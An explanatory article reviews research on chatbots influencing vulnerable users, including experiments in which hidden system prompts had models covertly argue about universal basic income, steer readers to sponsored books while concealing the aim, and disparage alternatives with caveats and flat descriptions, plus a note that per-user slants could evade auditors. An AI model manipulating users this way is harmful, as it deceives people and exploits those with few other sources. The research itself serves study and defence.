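# Vulnerable users and the risks of conversational AI as a dialogue partner

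## Who is vulnerable, and how a chatbot differs from an advert or a news feed

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Those in wide use today run on large language models, which are statistical models trained on huge amounts of text. Companies sell most of them as general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. People use both kinds to brainstorm, catch up on the news, choose what to buy and talk about their lives. Some of these people are lonely, ill, very young, poor or badly informed. Researchers, courts and legislators now ask whether chatbots can influence or harm them more than they do other users, and more than adverts, slanted news and political campaigns already do.

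ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). A university poll by Rainie and Anderson, in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), found that 65% had used them in the past week alone. Since the narrower question produced the higher figure, the gap probably comes from sampling and wording.

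The purposes people use chatbots for matter more here than the number of users. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, cites surveys finding that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, 14% of American adults use them for companionship or emotional support, and about a third of respondents in a British survey had sought emotional support from one in the past year. Political use is less common. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about those elections.

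### Traits, states and circumstances

A vulnerable user is a person whose traits, present state or circumstances make influence or harm from a chatbot more likely or more serious. Traits last for years and include chronic loneliness, low political knowledge and proneness to psychosis (loss of contact with reality through delusions or hallucinations). States, such as grief, a crisis or a week of bad sleep, are temporary. Circumstances are partly external and include poverty, youth, disability and a weak command of the language.

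A company can ask a new customer's age, but no question on the sign-up form can identify a bereavement that happens eight months later. Traits and states also combine. Psychiatrists often describe psychosis with a diathesis-stress model, in which a lasting disposition turns into illness under strain. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, report the suggestion that a chatbot available all night adds to the strain by making people lose sleep.

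Bioethicists first disputed the label "vulnerable" in the rules for medical research. Carol Levine and colleagues argued in 2004 that it stereotyped whole categories of people and had come to cover nearly every possible research subject. Both criticisms also apply to chatbots. A widow may not want a company to classify her as vulnerable and give her more guarded replies than her neighbour gets. And nearly everyone grieves, sleeps badly or runs short of money at some point. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in adults as well as minors, and only limited scientific evidence on minors, although lawmakers often single out the young.

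Asking what a person is vulnerable to is one way to keep the word "vulnerable" useful. Someone who reads English poorly may be unable to check a wrong answer about welfare benefits, but she isn't necessarily easier to sway with a political argument than anyone else.

### Three routes to greater harm

Expected harm is roughly the product of exposure, susceptibility and severity. Exposure is how often a person encounters an influence attempt or a harmful reply. Susceptibility is how much that person's beliefs, choices or feelings change after a given exposure. Severity is how much harm the change does, which can differ enormously between two people who changed by the same amount.

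In an invented example, a chatbot tends to recommend a phone contract that costs $200 a year more than it should. Ten thousand users have savings and ask for shopping advice twice a year. Another ten thousand have no savings and nobody else to ask, so they seek advice five times a year. Each time, 4% of either group take the expensive contract, which makes 800 bad purchases a year in the first group and 2,000 in the second. If one bad purchase in a hundred leads to a missed rent payment among people with savings, and one in five among people without, the first group misses 8 payments and the second misses 400.

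The poorer group suffers fifty times the harm, although the two groups are equally susceptible. An experimenter who showed everybody the recommendation once would measure 4% in both groups and could truthfully report no difference, but would miss the difference in harm. A newspaper that counted missed rent payments could just as easily make the reverse mistake and conclude that poor people are gullible.

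Exposure already varies with money and language. ChatGPT carries adverts only on its Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), so people who can't afford a more expensive plan can't avoid them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active adult users mainly write in a language other than English, and that the fastest relative growth since 2023 has been in less developed countries. According to JCOTS, about 7% of the world's languages are well represented on the internet, which gives some reason to expect worse replies in the rest. OpenAI's analysis also shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up, but it excludes everyone under 18, so it can't show how exposure grows among minors.

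### Whom adverts and slanted news moved

Much of the older evidence on susceptibility comes from politics. The strongest tool is the randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who sees a message, then compare them with those who don't. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated one such trial through the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 people. Some watched one or two current campaign adverts, and the rest watched an advert for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. Across 59 experiments, 49 adverts and 34,000 people, an advert shifted ratings of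 the candidate it targeted by 0.049 points on average in the intended direction. The standard error, roughly how far chance alone tends to throw an estimate off, was 0.020, so the effect was detectable but tiny. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error also of 0.7, so that change was indistinguishable from zero.

A small average effect could still hide a few people who are easily persuaded. Coppock and colleagues looked for such people and found little evidence of them. Independents moved about as much as party supporters, and people in battleground states about as much as people elsewhere. Democrats responded more to adverts for their own side, but Republicans showed no such pattern. However, the surveys were short and did not measure personality or interest in politics. The results do not show that lonely or mentally ill people resist persuasion as well as everyone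 else.

In a field experiment that randomised real adverts with more than 1.1 million impressions, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on precinct vote shares. Hewitt et al. (2024) note that small effects per person can still add up over a large amount of advertising and matter in a close race. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) raises the sharpest objection, that earlier research concentrates on averages when campaigns target particular groups. It cites a large field experiment in which the average effect was zero but some subgroups responded. This objection is directly relevant to chatbots, which can adapt to each person.

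In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), a well-known study of slanted news, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns whose cable systems had added the conservative channel by 2000 with towns whose systems had not. They estimated the Republican gain at 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Because this is an average over towns, it doesn't identify the viewers who changed their minds.

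The least informed people may not be the easiest to persuade. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that a message persuades people only if they first receive it, by noticing and understanding it, and then accept it. People who know more about politics are more likely to receive a message, but less likely to accept it if it clashes with what they already favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people with little knowledge receive a message and half of those accept it, so 10% are persuaded. If 50% of people with moderate knowledge receive it and 40% of those accept it, 20% are persuaded. If 90% of experts receive it and 10% of those accept it, 9% are persuaded. The middle group is persuaded most often in this example because most of the least informed never receive the message and most experts reject it.

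A chatbot might remove that protection, because it answers a question the person chose to ask, in words that person can follow. If reception rose to 90% for everybody and acceptance stayed the same, 45% of the least informed would change their views, compared with 36% of the moderately informed and still 9% of the experts. This is conjecture, but it is one reason that reassuring results about television adverts might not apply to chatbots.

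### Why differences between groups are hard to see

To call one group more susceptible than another, researchers must show a subgroup difference, which is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. This is harder to measure than an average effect. In Coppock and colleagues' breakdown by party and state, the average effect on ratings was 0.056, with a standard error of 0.020. The effect on Independents exceeded the effect on Republicans by 0.023, with a standard error of 0.051. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, or −0.08 to 0.12. Independents may therefore have moved less than Republicans, or they may have moved more, by as much as twice the average effect. Even the top of that range is a small shift on a five-point scale, so the study rules out large differences of this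 kind.

In a trial with *n* people, half of whom get the treatment, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*n*, where σ is the outcome's standard deviation (SD), the typical spread across people. If the sample is split into two equal groups, each group's estimate uses half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times larger. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their noise, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the two groups' effects therefore has a standard error of 4σ/√*n*, twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

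The difference in effect between two groups is often smaller than the average effect. Researchers commonly express effects in standard deviations (SDs) to compare results across different scales. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points, for example, a 2-point fall is an effect of 0.2 SD. A trial needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 SD at the usual 5% significance threshold. It needs about 12,500 to detect that the effect is 0.1 SD larger in one half of the sample than in the other. If the vulnerable group makes up only a tenth of the sample, it needs about 35,000, slightly more than Coppock and colleagues recruited over a whole presidential campaign. A chatbot trial with 1,000 participants that finds "no significant difference" for lonely users therefore usually provides very little evidence about whether they respond differently.

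Small samples can also make effects look larger than they are. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had printed only their statistically significant experiments, readers would have seen a few extreme results, and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those adverts. A striking result in one small vulnerable subgroup is suspect for the same reason.

Many studies of chatbots don't assign people to groups at random. They report a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together. Heavy use and loneliness may occur together because use isolates people, because isolated people seek company, or because something else, such as losing a job, causes both. Measuring the same people twice helps somewhat, since it shows which came first.

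### What a chatbot adds

Developers first train a model to predict likely text. They then use preference training to adjust it towards replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. This makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, but it can also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when this makes the reply less accurate or harms the user's interests. The company that offers the chatbot, known as the operator, then writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that users normally do not see. When someone sends a message, the software gives the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. Because these inputs can differ between users and the model generates replies with some randomness, two people who type the same question can get different answers.

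A television advert is the same for everyone who watches it. A news feed may choose different articles for different readers, but it doesn't usually write a new one in response to a reader's objection. A chatbot does. If a user says an argument doesn't fit her situation, the next reply can address that situation, and a chatbot with memory can keep adapting to her over weeks. Diel and colleagues propose a loop in which a user's false belief enters the chatbot's memory, shapes later replies and returns to the user looking like outside confirmation. Most work on this loop is still theoretical.

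A person in crisis at four in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to, because friends are asleep and helplines have queues. That can be a comfort as well as a danger. JCOTS lists features that prolong conversations, and weak mechanisms for ending them, among the design choices associated with emotional harm, but acknowledges that there is little evidence of cause and effect across whole populations.

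Viewers know that a campaign paid for its advert, and they can discount it. A chatbot's reply has no visible sponsor and often sounds equally even-handed whether it is right, wrong or following a slanted system prompt. This makes covert persuasion possible, meaning influence built into ordinary replies without the user being told. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. The figure is hard to interpret, because successful covert persuasion would leave no such feeling, and some people feel manipulated when nobody has tried to manipulate them.

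ChatGPT now carries open advertising. It picks adverts to suit the current conversation and, where settings allow, the user's wider history with the product. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts are clearly labelled, stay separate from the answers and do not influence them. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because private chatbot replies leave no public record. Coppock and colleagues, by comparison, could choose their adverts from commercial records of what campaigns had bought and broadcast.

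### How much of the literature on harm is evidence

More Americans say chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than say chatbots help them (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). There is less research on the question than that opinion might suggest. Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles from five databases and kept 119 on mental health harms from chatbots built on language models.

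| Topic | Articles | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to set prompts, 5 interview studies, 1 experiment |
| Over-reliance in thinking and study | 15 | 5 correlational studies, 3 experiments |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | 19 one-off correlational studies, 1 that followed people over time, 1 experiment |
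| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 test of replies to set prompts |

About 40 of the 119 articles are purely conceptual. Another 20 or so grade a chatbot's replies to prepared prompts, which can show that a bad reply is possible but not how it affects a reader, who may ignore it. Roughly half the articles have data from or about users, mostly from surveys, interviews and forum posts. Only five articles are experiments, and three of those concern thinking and study. These counts are approximate because Diel and colleagues count some articles under more than one design. Their raters agreed only moderately on which articles to include. Diel and colleagues also deliberately left out work on benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

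The better-designed studies do not clearly show that chatbot use causes dependence, or that dependence causes anxiety and depression. In a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Diel and colleagues say they found no randomised controlled trials, although they describe one with 981 participants. In that trial, the use assigned to participants made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had a higher risk of problematic use, but this is a correlation, and people already in difficulty may have chosen to use it more.

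## A field experiment on covert political persuasion by a chatbot

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was too blatant to go unnoticed, but a more careful company could have its chatbot raise a political view only in conversations where it fits. Most experiments on chatbots and politics can't show how well this would work, because the researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot that argued from the start. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead ran their own chatbot for twelve weeks and let people use it mostly as they liked.

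### Eight weeks of hidden instructions

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up. The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and file uploads, and participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent the first four weeks getting used to it and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

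The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. For one group of 1,422, they added a paragraph to the system prompt instructing the model to bring up universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, and to argue against the user's earlier opinion of it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the added paragraph. So did the remaining 632, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about UBI.

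Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because it was a topic on which persuasion seemed likely to work. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits easily into conversations about money and work. AI companies also have an evident interest in it as a possible response to job losses their products may cause.

Among the 2,566 people who finished the final survey, covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The result is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which the researchers had committed to in advance but which ignores the possibility that the arguments backfired. None of the seven earlier weekly surveys showed a detectable effect. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times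 as much.

To illustrate the size of these effects, the researchers treated one survey question, about a UBI of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a five-point opinion scale, the covert effect was 0.05 points, about the same as the effect Coppock and colleagues found for a campaign advert in 2016.

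### From the average to the people reached

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people to whom the chatbot never mentioned UBI. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end 60% had seen at least one mention, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

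The model didn't always argue the assigned side when it mentioned UBI. When it had to oppose the policy, it often described the benefits before it expressed any doubt. Velez and colleagues therefore separately counted the conversations in which it did argue the assigned side. Among people who finished the survey, the hidden paragraph raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points.

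This makes it possible to estimate the effect on the people the chatbot reached. Suppose the paragraph moved them by *d* on average and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect for the whole group, 0.034 SD, is then 0.51 × *d*, so *d* = 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. The researchers, working from unrounded figures, report 0.068. The confidence interval widens by the same factor and runs from zero to 0.136.

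The calculation assumes that the paragraph never prevented a persuasive conversation that would otherwise have taken place, and that it changed opinions only through such conversations. The first assumption is safe enough, since fewer than 1% of people in the other groups had a persuasive conversation. The second is less certain, because a hedged mention of UBI might also shift someone's opinion slightly.

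Rarity alone does not explain the small effect. If the people reached had moved by about 0.36 SD, as they did after an open conversation, the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. The researchers also used each person's conversations from the first month to predict how many openings for UBI they would later provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

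Part of the reason may be length, since the sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. The tenfold gap also probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when a covert mention might already be weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, and an estimated 0.14 SD for those it reached. These people weren't a random selection, so the comparison is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

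### What made single conversations persuasive

A chatbot can change people's opinions even when its instructions are hidden from them. During the first month, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned each of 4,423 participants to a chatbot with a hidden instruction either to present social media as good for mental health or to cover both sides. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided instruction moved opinions by 0.17 SD at the time and 0.10 SD three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

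The researchers hadn't registered this side experiment in advance. Another limit is that the chatbot had instructions to stop arguing if someone mentioned distress or a mental health problem, and to respond to that instead. This was a responsible precaution, but it kept persuasion out of the conversations in which a vulnerable person might have been easiest to influence.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, also found that a chatbot's hidden slant shifts people's decisions when they discuss the topic with it. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing a budget among four public services, then discuss the plan with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some participants unknowingly got a version with a liberal or conservative slant. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget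 by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

Most of the evidence on open persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the user's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o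 made more than 25 such claims per conversation when asked for facts. A sentence or two about UBI can include only a few such claims.

Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Someone who wants to persuade people therefore doesn't need to own a leading model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of the study, adds in AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

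Information about the individual user added surprisingly little to the models' persuasiveness, 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This is mildly reassuring about targeted manipulation, but the models had only people's opinions and reasons, and in some versions facts such as age, gender and party. They had no information about who was lonely, in debt or recently bereaved, so the result doesn't show how much more persuasive a chatbot could be if it exploited those circumstances.

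The evidence is mixed on how much the back-and-forth itself adds. In the British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ because a conversation helps mainly by leaving room for more information.

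Real elections are a harder test, since most voters already have a preference. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed preferences more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect remained at a follow-up more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

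Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found similar persistence for GPT-4o, with 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at that rate, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to roughly 0.14 SD. That would still be about twice the covert effect among people reached, down from five times.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The fact-heavy approach, among the best at changing attitudes, was the worst of eight at producing signatures. The most effective approach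 was a mixture that could also appeal to emotion, ask for small commitments first and help people plan when to act.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but signatures came mostly from people who already did. The UBI experiment could not detect whether a chatbot can move existing supporters to act, because its chatbot always argued against participants' views and the researchers measured opinions rather than actions. A chatbot that quietly encourages users to act on views they already hold might have more success. However, signing a petition is easy, and the participants were paid volunteers.

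### How often people bring up politics

The one-conversation experiments ensure that participants discuss a political issue with the chatbot, which users of an ordinary chatbot may not do. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. At that 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election two or three times a year. Velez and colleagues found a similar share on their own platform, where 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Abortion came up in 0.04% and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems, so the chatbot would have had fewer chances to bring up many other political causes than it had with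 UBI.

Zaller's point that a message must reach people before it can persuade them therefore still applies to chatbots. Velez and colleagues add that the people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, and that such people's opinions are usually the hardest to change.

However, averages over an ordinary week understate political use on the days when it matters most. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which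 of them best matched his values. Such users know little about the choices and ask for a recommendation, so a slanted chatbot would not have to bring up politics itself.

A company could also instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The open chatbot raised the same two suspicions by 1.55 and 1.28 SD, so most people in the covert group probably noticed very little.

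Velez and colleagues think some features of their design made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. They picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people for using the chatbot and steered them towards economic topics. Other features may have made it harder. The researchers used only a system prompt, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. People had used the chatbot for just four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information.

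The researchers also argue that independent auditors could catch a company by repeatedly sending its chatbot the same questions and watching for changes. This would probably detect a slant that every user gets. In this experiment, though, the chatbot argued for UBI with some users and against it with others, depending on their earlier answers. An auditor using an account with no history might miss this kind of persuasion.

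### Who moved more

Trusting a chatbot could plausibly make people more susceptible to its persuasion. The covert persuasion moved participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 SD and those who had not by 0.021 SD. If trust made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this 0.039 SD 38% of the time (*p* = 0.38). The *p*-value implies a confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.05 to 0.13 SD, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one several times larger than the average effect.

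The covert effect was also larger among people who had used the platform most during the first month and among those who had used AI moderately often before the study. Most of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance, and with 17 subgroups a few large ones are to be expected. The strength of a person's original opinion made no detectable difference to covert persuasion. In the open conversation, people with stronger views moved slightly less, but this result was no longer reliable when the researchers excluded people who had started neutral.

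In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who knew about a topic did not appear to be less influenced by the slanted models. The researchers also asked for opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The models influenced these opinions too, and the results were the same when the researchers looked only at people who had never heard of the subject.

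Knowledge of AI may have helped people resist persuasion a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed less on conservative topics (*p* = 0.01). Two other comparisons gave weaker evidence of the same pattern, and most gave none. Only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans claimed this knowledge, and they may have differed from the others in many ways, so Fisher and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for later research. Just over half the people who got a slanted model recognised the slant, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't.

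None of these researchers recruited people because they were vulnerable. The people who finished the UBI experiment had kept up with tasks or surveys for weeks before the persuasion began, and 84% of them had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Velez and colleagues checked whether their groups were alike on 20 characteristics, including age, education and income but not loneliness or mental health. The other experiments relied on adults who take online surveys for money. These experiments can't show whether teenagers, or people with delusions or depression, are easier to persuade.

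### Warnings and lessons

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Of 3,208 Americans, a randomly chosen group read the warning before talking with a model that argued against their political views. The warning reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) and had no detectable effect on general trust in AI. Some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this gave them no clear extra protection.

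The result also helps in judging the UBI experiment, whose consent form contained something like a warning. Even if that warning had halved the effect of the covert persuasion, the effect without it would have been only about 0.07 SD across the whole group.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used a more partisan warning in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed them a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, which may explain why the warning worked when noticing a slant had not helped Fisher and colleagues' participants. Someone who only begins to suspect a slant halfway through a conversation may already have accepted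 several of the arguments. The warning worked about equally well regardless of how much people trusted AI or thought they knew about the topic.

ChatGPT was right in this experiment, at least according to most economists. It had instructions to truthfully correct common misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning. A user who learns to distrust a chatbot's political arguments may also reject accurate information, which could harm someone with few other sources.

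*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained. It reports that they became harder to persuade and rated their own understanding of AI more highly. But neither that rating nor their trust in AI explained why they became harder to persuade, so a questionnaire about AI literacy may be a poor way to find the users who need help.

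Orchinik and Rand's participants talked with the model soon after reading the warning, and the researchers tested them again right afterward. A notice that a company shows once, when someone opens an account, might have little effect months later. The researchers also excluded people who failed checks for attention and for automated responses, 312 of the 2,361 recruits in the larger experiment. This is normal in online surveys, but it removes some of the people least likely to read a warning carefully.

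## Sponsored recommendations in chatbot advice

Covert political persuasion had little effect partly because people seldom talk to chatbots about politics. Companies selling products have an easier task, since users ask chatbots which book, flight or loan to choose and may decide minutes after reading the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how many of these choices a chatbot can redirect when its operator tells it to favour certain products.

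### An experiment with 2,012 readers

The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles costing between $2.99 and $10. Of the books each person saw, software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

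Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked with a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. In the placement condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion condition, the system prompt told it to steer people towards the sponsored books. A third chatbot group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. For a fourth group, the system prompt told the model to hide what it was doing.

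| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Salvi and colleagues found that moving from a search page to a chatbot did not reliably change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over placement alone. They found no significant differences between the five models.

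The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22% reported any bias under open persuasion and 15% under hidden persuasion, but those who did usually named the right books. The labelled group scored only 35%, even though the labels were on the screen. Some people may not have thought of an openly labelled recommendation as biased, in which case the score understates how many read the labels.

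Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, which seems too generous. About two thirds of participants chose $1 over a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. With about 400 people in each group, the comparison could also easily miss a difference of five or six percentage points.

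The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

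### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people, classifying every book description in the persuasion conversations by eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that make it less appealing. Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Plainly false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points between sponsored and unsponsored books.

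A regression then estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with a sponsored choice. A conversation in which the model attached caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was an estimated 21 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it attached them equally to all books. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. General praise had no significant association with a sponsored choice.

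The regression is weak evidence about whether praise works, because the models praised nearly every sponsored book and left almost no conversations without praise to compare. The models also chose their own tactics, and undecided readers may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. The hidden condition still offers some further support. When the models had to conceal their aim, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the differences in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the drop in persuasion.

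Caveats could be a particular problem for someone with nobody else to ask. Shoppers know to discount praise from a seller, but a remark that the cheapest phone contract "may have patchy coverage" sounds like ordinary care. A person who knows the market might check the claim, while someone who doesn't may just rule the contract out.

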